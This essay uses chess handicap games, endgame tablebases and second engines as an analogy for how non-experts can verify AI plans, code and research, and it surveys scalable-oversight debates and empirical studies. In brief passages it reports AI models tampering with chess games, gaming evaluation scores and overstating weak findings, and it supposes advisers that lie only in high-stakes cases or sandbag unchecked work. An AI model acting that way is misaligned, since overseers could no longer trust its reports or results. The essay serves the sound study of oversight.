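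Games in which an engine starts with fewer pieces than its opponent are a good test of whether to judge it by its record or by how its position looks. Volunteers have adapted versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that builds on the ideas behind AlphaZero, to play humans at a handicap. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 in fast online games to a version that played without one of its knights. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he also lost a match 9.5–4.5 when Leela started without a rook, although he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

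Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest with an even larger handicap. Leela played without its queen and its opponents without one knight, so by the beginner's count Leela started six points behind. Each player had about three minutes for the whole game. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly against players with the International Master title. It often kept the position closed, so its opponents struggled to make progress without giving back material. Opponents who won needed more than 70 moves on average.

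A beginner who looked only at Leela's record would have predicted most of the results correctly, even though the piece count favored its opponent in every one of these games.

The organisers later gave each player an extra second per move, and the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize, which required a positive score over 30 consecutive games. Ignoring draws, an evenly matched player would achieve that in about 43 per cent of attempts. Xiong's overall score was 20–14, only about one standard error above even, and he had a losing record on his first day. His result makes it unlikely that he is much weaker than this version of Leela, but it can't show that he is stronger.

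### What a record leaves out

A record comes from games played under particular conditions, and the beginner may want advice under different ones. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela played without a rook.

| Time for the human player | Average rating of opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
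| Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating at which the formula would predict the actual score. Someone who knew only the fast games would expect Leela to score about 0.99 per game against the players in the slow games, giving up less than half a point in 31 games. It gave up nine points. Leela played at about the same speed in both, but the opponents in the slow games had more time to work through complicated positions. Many of them were also young and probably better than their ratings, which may account for part of the gap.

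Smaller changes, such as which colour Leela plays, also affect its results. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes a survey of fast games played by the version that starts without a queen and gives its opponents no handicap in return. A human needed an online rating of about 2767 to break even when Leela had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. A beginner would probably not have thought to ask which colour Leela had in the games that made its reputation.

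Wins also don't show that the individual moves were good. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the handicap versions to someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who often chooses rock. Playing paper every time wins more than choosing at random, but a better opponent could exploit it. Similarly, Leela accepts a worse position by retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, because human opponents tend to make mistakes later if the pieces stay on the board. A beginner who copied that retreat against a strong engine would end up with a worse position.

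Rare failures are another gap. If an adviser ruins one game in 100, the chance of seeing no ruined game in 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Three hundred games without a failure rule out a failure rate much above 1 per cent, but not a rate of 0.5 per cent. This hardly matters in chess, because a ruined game loses one point and the average score already includes that loss. It would matter a great deal if one failure did more harm than 1,000 successes did good. The beginner would need about 3,000 games without a failure to be equally sure that the rate is below one in 1,000.

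An adviser who is waiting for an important game to lie will have the same record as an honest one until that game, so no number of good results can tell them apart. This is a problem for the approach Arbital's page suggests, in which we might infer an agent's goal from what its past actions brought about and expect similar consequences in future. Aphyer planned a betrayal of this kind within a single game. The beginner can make such a betrayal harder by using test games that the adviser can't distinguish from important ones, so that it must either risk lying in a test or stay honest in the important games.

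A win may not come from playing chess well. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some AI models tampered with the game instead of winning it fairly.

### Working backwards from checkmate

For positions with few pieces, a beginner does not have to rely on anybody's record. An endgame tablebase is a database that contains the correct result for every position with certain pieces. According to Haque (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, each entry records the result with perfect play, the best moves and a measure such as the number of plies to mate. The program that builds the table starts with finished games and works backwards:

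1. It marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new. The positions left over are draws.

If White's king is on b6 and rook on c8, a Black king on a8 is checkmated. If the rook is still on c1 and it is White's turn, White can play it to c8, so that position is won in one ply. If Black's king is instead on b8, with the rook on c1 and Black to move, its only legal move is to a8, so Black is lost in two plies. The program does the same minimax calculation as in the small game tree, but it does this for every position and stores the answers.

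Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first. Lichess' *Op1* explains that correctly building one table for 8-piece endings with rooks and pawns would require 175 others. If the program let pawns promote only to queens, 8 would be enough, but some entries would be wrong because occasionally the only good move is to promote to a rook, bishop or knight.

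Tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings but leaving aside castling. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* says that building one full set took five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 90 times as many with eight. Lichess does not expect a full set of 8-piece tables in the foreseeable future, but it now offers those in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. These tables cover only 1.3 per cent of all 8-piece positions but about half of the 8-piece endings that people reach, and they take up about 69 terabytes.

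Some of the wins in these tables are extremely long. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists the records, some measured in moves to checkmate and others only in moves to conversion, which means mate or the first capture or promotion that leads to another won ending.

| Pieces | Longest known win, in moves | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 30 | Mate |
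| 5 | 115 | Mate |
| 6 | 262 | Mate |
| 7 | 549 | Mate |
| 7 | 517 | Conversion |
| 8 | 584 | Conversion |

The 8-piece figure is the longest the researcher Marc Bourzutschky had found by 2022, but it is not a proven maximum. The comparable figure for seven pieces is 517. Early in the 549-move win, White promotes a pawn to a knight instead of a queen, which a beginner would surely reject.

Such play can look odd even to strong players, as John Nunn found, and ChessBase calls it "god chess". In a 1984 world championship game between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, the only move that would draw put a bishop in the corner of the board. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and anyone can now confirm it at once with the site's tables. Engines without tables can also misjudge positions. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position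 that an engine rates as only slightly better for Black, although Black can force a win.

A tablebase shows a beginner the result of each legal move, so they don't have to check every line, which would be impossible. If an adviser recommends giving up a knight in a 7-piece ending, the beginner can look up whether this wins, draws or loses without judging the adviser's skill or honesty. But most decisions in a game come when there are far more than eight pieces on the board, and no tablebase covers those positions.

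### What a proof leaves to trust

A tablebase is only as reliable as the programs that build and read it. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* collects mistakes found in earlier tables. One program failed to record certain checkmates as losses. This error damaged 7 four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, then spread to many six-piece tables. Other errors came from faulty processors, memory and disks. In a computer checkers championship, the program KingsRow lost a drawn game because it misread a correct table.

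Good results don't prove that a table is correct. In 1975 the grandmaster David Bronstein won an adjourned game with the help of a table for queen endings that was later found to contain errors. The errors evidently did no harm in the positions he needed.

In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd greatly reduced the amount of software a user has to trust. He wrote the laws of chess, except those on pawns and castling, as definitions in formal logic. He then used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a logical argument, to confirm that each entry in his tables followed from those definitions. The checking part of such a program is typically only a few hundred lines long. The method was demanding, though, and covered only endings with four pieces and no pawns.

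Someone must still check that the definitions describe chess. There were about 60 of them. One allowed a rook to move to another square on the same file or rank, and a separate one was needed to stop it from jumping over pieces. Without the second definition, the theorem prover would have accepted a table that was correct for a different game.

The user must also know which rules the table assumes. The 517-move win contains no captures or pawn moves, so in a tournament the defender could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule long before the end. The table is correct if the rule doesn't apply, but it could mislead a beginner who is playing under it. Some tables take the rule into account, and Lichess warns its users when the rule might change the result.

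Hurd and Haworth give an example in which this kind of confusion makes an engine play absurdly. White has a queen against a rook and can take the rook for nothing. The table correctly gives the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move, but the engine treats it as the number of moves until mate. Taking the rook starts a new, longer count, so the engine rates the capture as a step away from mate. It gives check instead and keeps leaving the rook where it is.

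### Asking a second engine

In a position with no tablebase, a beginner can ask a second engine whether the adviser's move is good. This is quick and often sensible, but the beginner now has to decide whether to trust the checker. Three conditions make that reasonable:

1. The checker has proved that it can tell good moves from bad ones in positions like this.
2. The beginner knows what the checker is trying to achieve, and it is what the beginner wants.
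3. The checker's mistakes are independent of the adviser's.

A good record is evidence of competence, with the limits already described. Stockfish has beaten nearly every other engine, but The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which it wrongly rated its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. Luke McShane, the grandmaster who writes the magazine's chess column, notes that humans can readily see that Stockfish has no way in. Stockfish still won the match, so this weakness was not visible in its overall record.

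The handicap versions of Leela show why the checker's objective matters. They are extremely strong, but they are built to beat humans from bad positions. They often allow an early draw by repetition while they are behind, and they avoid exchanges that would be objectively better. A beginner who used one to check a move for a level game against another engine could get bad advice, even though the program has an excellent record and is not designed to deceive. An ordinary engine's advice can also be wrong for a beginner, because it rates a move as if an engine will play the rest of the game.

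How much a competent and well-meaning checker adds depends on how independent the checker is of the adviser. Suppose 100 of an adviser's proposed moves are bad, and the checker would normally miss ten of them. If the adviser and checker also tend to overlook the same kind of mistake, the checker will miss every bad move of that kind.

| Share of the adviser's mistakes in the shared blind spot | Bad moves that the checker approves |
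|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 20% | 28 |
| 50% | 55 |
| All | 100 |

More copies of the same checker would not solve this, because they would all miss the half of the mistakes in the blind spot, and 50 bad moves would still get through. An engine with a different design may help more, since the fortress game shows that Stockfish and Leela do not always make the same mistakes. If they disagree, the beginner can't tell which is right but can look for a move that both accept, though this will sometimes mean giving up the best move.

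People who build tablebases have faced the same problem. Eugene Nalimov tested each of his tables with a separate program, which found some faulty ones. Hurd and Haworth point out that this program shared 80 per cent of its code with the one that made the tables, so an error in the shared code could affect both. When Jonathan Schaeffer's team compared its checkers tables with those from a completely independent computation, it found errors in both sets.

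Independent programs can agree on one measure and differ on another. Nalimov's tables and Christoph Wirth's contained the same number of mutual zugzwangs, which are positions where each side would be better off if the other had to move. This was good evidence that both had the results right. But Wirth had used software that sometimes recorded a win as one ply too long, and counting zugzwangs would not reveal that error.

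A beginner could use tablebases to measure how often two engines go wrong in the same positions. Both engines would choose moves in 1,000 endgame positions without access to the tables, and the beginner would compare their choices with the correct moves. If each engine goes wrong in 100 positions and their errors are independent, both should go wrong in about ten. If both go wrong in 60, the checker would have missed more than half of the adviser's mistakes. However, the test covers only endgames, and engines that rarely go wrong together there might still make the same mistakes in positions with more pieces, which tablebases don't cover.

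## How far the chess lessons hold for real AI plans

Counting wins, looking up endgames and consulting a second engine all depend on things chess provides. To see which of these checks carry over, suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI to move the shop's customer records to a new database. The AI proposes a plan, and the shopkeeper, who can't program, has to approve or reject it. Like the chess beginner, the shopkeeper knows roughly what they want: every record should arrive, the shop should stay open and the monthly bill should fall.

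### What chess provides

| | Chess | Moving the records |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Anyone can list the legal moves | Nobody has a full list of what may happen |
| Result | A win, draw or loss that both players accept | Problems may appear months later, and people may disagree about how much they matter |
| Retries | Hundreds of games at almost no cost | One move, with the only customers the shop has |
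| Stronger judge | An engine can review the game | Perhaps only another AI of about the same ability |

In chess, Black's best reply can be worked out from the board, even if a beginner overlooks it. A real plan can fail because of something nobody thought to mention. For example, an AI's plan to change a shop's database might break an old accounting program that reads the database once a month and that nobody remembers. If the AI doesn't know about the program either, thinking longer about the plan won't reveal the danger, and a proof that the plan is safe would cover only the programs somebody had listed.

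In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the AI researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that chess is easy to evaluate because "you could just look at who won". But he doubted that people have a good way to tell which economic policies are good, even though governments have tried many of them.

Even a clear failure may reveal little about who caused it. A comment under John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a product that 100 workers build together, which fails if any one of them makes a mistake. Suppose each worker has a 99 per cent chance of doing their part correctly. The product then works with probability

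0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the product fails, the chance that a particular worker made a mistake rises from 1 per cent to 0.01/0.63, or about 1.6 per cent. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about that worker's part, whereas an engine can go through a lost chess game and usually find the losing move.

The shopkeeper could ask how the AI's earlier database moves at other shops went. The answer would be useful evidence, but those shops may not have had a forgotten accounting program. Similarly, Leela's record in fast games did not predict its results against players with more time.

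### What makes some real plans easier to check

Real plans also have some advantages over chess plans, the most important being that usually nobody is trying to make them fail. In chess, a single bad line among the 900 a three-move plan allows will ruin the plan, because Black will choose it. But if moving the shopkeeper's records can go in 900 equally likely ways and one of them loses data, the chance of losing data is 1 in 900.

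This also makes spot checks worthwhile. If 90 of the 900 ways lead to trouble, testing 30 at random will miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. A chess player can't rely on a sample like this, since Black doesn't choose replies at random. But some real plans have opponents too. A thief who wants the customer records will look for the one weakness in the new database, and an AI sabotaging the plan could put the flaw where nobody was likely to test.

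The shopkeeper can also ask for a plan that is easier to check. The AI could copy the records, run both databases for a month, compare the totals every night and switch back if they differ. This costs more, but it gives the shopkeeper a harmless trial and a result that anyone can read. Paul Christiano makes this point with a pile of sand that is supposed to be more than six inches tall. Checking whether a pile is just over six inches takes precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

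A chess beginner who insists on plans they understand will reject many winning sacrifices, and a strong opponent may punish the safer moves they play instead. A shopkeeper who chooses the simpler of an AI's plans probably loses only some money. Asking for a simple plan works less well when no simple plan is good enough, which may be the case when looking for a new drug.

### Whether checking is easier than making

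A solved Sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, whereas a beginner can often neither find nor check a winning chess sacrifice. Whether AI work is more like the Sudoku or the sacrifice matters a great deal to people who hope AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe.

Leike claims that evaluating is easier than generating in many fields, including research on AI alignment. For example, sports spectators can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. For harder work, he proposes letting AI help with the evaluation. People would first train an AI on tasks they can judge reliably, then use it to help them judge harder tasks, train another AI on those, and so on. Someone might never find the bug in a large program, for instance, but could confirm it once an AI identified the faulty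 line and an input that made the program fail.

If an AI critic points out that a program for delivery dates fails on 29 February, a shopkeeper who can't read the program can enter that date and see the error. If the program works but is so tangled that every future change will be expensive, the critic can point this out too, but no input will demonstrate it, and the shopkeeper is left with one AI's word against another's. Leike's argument therefore works best for flaws that somebody can demonstrate, such as a bad chess move with a short refutation.

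Leike recognised that people would find it hard to know when to trust the assistant, particularly if an AI understood better than they did which tasks they could check. He also proposed a way to measure progress. Researchers take a real answer, add a subtle flaw to one copy, and show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without help from an AI. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can measure how much the help improves detection even when the evaluator couldn't judge the answer alone. However, evaluators may spot signs of editing in the flawed version without understanding what is wrong with it. In an experiment Leike described, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model, though he called the effect fairly subtle.

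Wei gives a similar example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: a team may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check whether the site works. But a visitor who sees the photos load can't see whether strangers can read private messages, so the quick check covers only part of what the visitor would mean by "works".

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that such hidden flaws are normal. He writes that if he closely studied an object in his home, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know what to look for. His best guess is that Christiano disagrees mainly because Christiano thinks solutions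 are generally easy to verify.

One objection is that Wentworth would still do better to buy a refrigerator than to build one. In an invented example, designing a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours, finding all its important flaws takes 500, and a buyer spends one hour choosing. Checking takes one-twentieth as long as designing, as Leike would expect, but 500 times as long as the buyer is willing to spend, which is Wentworth's complaint. The buyer ends up with a refrigerator that keeps food cold but has some annoying faults. Buying is still a good choice for a refrigerator, but it would be a bad one for a safety method if the method's fault were serious enough.

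Wentworth has also given a mathematical counterexample. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Christiano replies that a customer doesn't need such a method. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, but a customer who asked for a program that stops can reject it and ask for one that obviously does.

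Wentworth answers that the supplier may be looking for work that seems obviously right but isn't. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would agree to review. Christiano points out that hardly anyone would agree to write papers under such a rule either. He accepts that finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, because an attacker needs only one weak spot while the defender has to protect everything. But he thinks people can usually confirm a hole once a second AI has found it. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

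Wentworth objects that when people cannot recognise a flaw even after hearing about it, we would not expect to notice. Christiano suggests looking in fields where the truth comes out later. If Alice says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the program. This works well for showing that a flaw exists. It doesn't help show that there is none, which is mainly what the person approving the program wants to know, because a program that has survived every attack so far may still have a hole. A contest entry also resembles an ordinary chess trap more than it resembles an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can find the mistake.

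*The Verification Horizon* argues that in programming, reliably checking a solution has become harder than producing one, now that AI agents can easily generate complicated candidates. Any automatic check is also only a stand-in for what the person wants. In the shopkeeper's case, a test that counts the records before and after the move would pass even if every telephone number had ended up beside the wrong name.

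#### Plans that depend on what happens

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, makes a different objection. He argues that the plan someone reads resembles a story, while the real plan is more like a tree. He imagines an AI that proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, and use what it learns to build tiny machines. No reader can check what the AI will do after an experiment whose result nobody knows yet, so approving the plan means trusting how the AI will think later.

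A chess line and a chess plan differ in the same way. The shopkeeper's plan might read "copy the records, test them, switch over", which is a single line. If a plan like this has 20 steps and each can turn out in three ways, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. But the shopkeeper can approve the copying, see how it went, and then decide about the next step, which takes 20 decisions in all.

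Approving a plan one step at a time helps if the AI can pause and the early steps do no lasting harm. The shopkeeper must also be able to judge each step, which the chess beginner often can't. Soares was writing about plans powerful enough to end the danger from advanced AI, where it may be impossible to pause or to undo a step. His argument is much weaker against a plan to move a shop's records.

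#### Research that is easy or hard to evaluate

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it rather than giving a general answer.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a clear measure improved | Making a program run faster |
| Normal science, including mathematics | They test predictions, repeat experiments and check proofs | Finding out whether a training method makes a model more honest |
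| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Predicting whether a future AI would seek power |

Timing a program shows whether it has become faster, but someone must still check that its answers are right. The copies of Claude that worked on weak-to-strong training, for example, sometimes gamed their score. Testing a claim about honesty requires a well-designed experiment, which other researchers can repeat. A claim about a future AI may be impossible to test by experiment until that AI exists. (These examples are not Carlsmith's.)

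Carlsmith thinks that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual questions, as philosophy and political debate show. He is unsure how far AI assistance can help, and finds it hard to imagine, for instance, that it could let average online workers judge new research in string theory. He proposes that AI systems first do a great deal of experimental alignment research, including tests of the evaluation methods, and that people then use the improved methods on conceptual work.

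Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the AI that produced it. Researchers could study how an AI behaves on tasks they can check and use this to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. This has the same weakness as trusting a chess adviser's record, because an AI working against its users could save its poor research for the tasks they can't check. He says that people facing such an AI would need stricter standards of evaluation, and that it might also withhold good research it was able to do.

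### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of expert work that a non-expert can partly check. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, as Hurd's theorem prover did for chess endgames. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, even if the AI meant to deceive. But an ordinary written proof leaves out steps that experts are supposed to fill in, so a reader needs to know the field well enough to notice when a missing step is false.

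Somebody must still check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the person who writes the statement in Lean forgets to say "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. An AI could give a correct proof that the statement is false, and Lean would accept it, but this would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem. The check is also silent on whether a result is new or worth having.

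Machine checking is most useful when the statement is short and the proof is long, because a person can read the statement carefully and leave the proof to the computer. In many real tasks, the statement is long and the proof is short. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* includes the case of someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app. Stating exactly what the code should do, in a form a computer could check, would take at least as much work as writing the code. Another example is an AI that offers a formal proof that one refrigerator is the best for a certain buyer. The buyer would have to confirm the proof's assumptions about what they value in the long run, and may not understand their own values well enough to do so.

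### People approving plans for everyday tasks

Most people who use AI agents receive plans in ordinary language. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people recruited online could judge such plans. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six tasks and carried it out in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half, chosen independently of the first group, could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

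The researchers counted a judgement as correct if the participant trusted a plan that got full marks for quality or distrusted one that didn't. The table gives the range across the four groups, and the last column shows the average quality in the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Quality of the AI's plan, out of 5 | Participants who judged the plan correctly | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
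| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would be right about the last three and wrong about the first three, and score 50 per cent. The two groups that could not edit the plans averaged 50 and 51 per cent, so on average they were no better than that person at telling good plans from flawed ones.

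In the currency task, the AI's original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan raised the agent's success rate on this task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But participants also damaged good plans, and average quality fell slightly across the six tasks.

Watching the agent act was more useful in one case. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It was right 3 to 6 per cent of the time when it worked alone, and still only 22 to 23 per cent when participants approved each action. Participants could compare the itinerary with the request in front of them, which is easier than predicting from a plan what the agent will do.

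The low trust scores somewhat exaggerate the participants' mistakes. When the agent worked alone from the flawed plan, it still paid the credit card bill correctly in 78 per cent of cases. People who expected a correct result were therefore usually right, but the study counted them as wrong. The participants were also spending imaginary money. Today's agents are far better than one based on GPT-3.5 and make fewer mistakes, but people may be no better at noticing the ones that remain.

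### Reviewing code when there is too much of it

Programmers have a stronger reason to check AI work, because they have to keep working with the program afterwards. Most of them propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on and approve before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. (Hao He led this study, and Gaole He led the one on everyday plans.) In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked for the number of completed pull requests per engineer to double within a year.

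The company reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
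| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Review by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

People at this company kept reviewing pull requests. For every 100 pull requests earlier, there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before undoing it, so the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes can stay low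 because people are paying less attention. An AI reviewer is a safe replacement only if it meets the three conditions for delegating a check, and the company's figures can't show whether it did.

This company is unusual because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools, but public projects have had similar problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", contributors who seem to run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. These contributors therefore already received less review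 than others before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests.

Another analysis of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved such work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people with little responsibility for the code than when it came from core members. One would expect newcomers' work to get more scrutiny, since they know the program less well and may be less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

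Careful reviewers seem to need more time for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently. Unlike a chess beginner, these programmers often have the skill to check the work, but the AI produces changes faster than they can read them.

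### Experts judging AI research

Evaluators have even less to go on in research, because no test shows whether a paper has answered its question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model and more for running experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions and were about as well qualified to judge as anyone could be, then reviewed the results.

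The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like those in the original papers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as important findings. They also stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in nearly all the same ways.

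The agents had asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case, at least, AI systems were better at recognising poor research than at doing good research, as Leike would expect. A non-expert who had read only the AI reviews would have been right to reject both papers.

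Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have changed the verdict, and they plan to repeat the study with newer models.

Most research gets much less expert attention. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. An AI company could therefore submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, like a chess adviser who shows a beginner only the games it won. The expert reviewers in the study avoided this problem, but the papers they judged all had obvious faults. A well-written paper with a subtle mistake would be a harder test, and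 closer to what a beginner faces when a strong player recommends a bad move.
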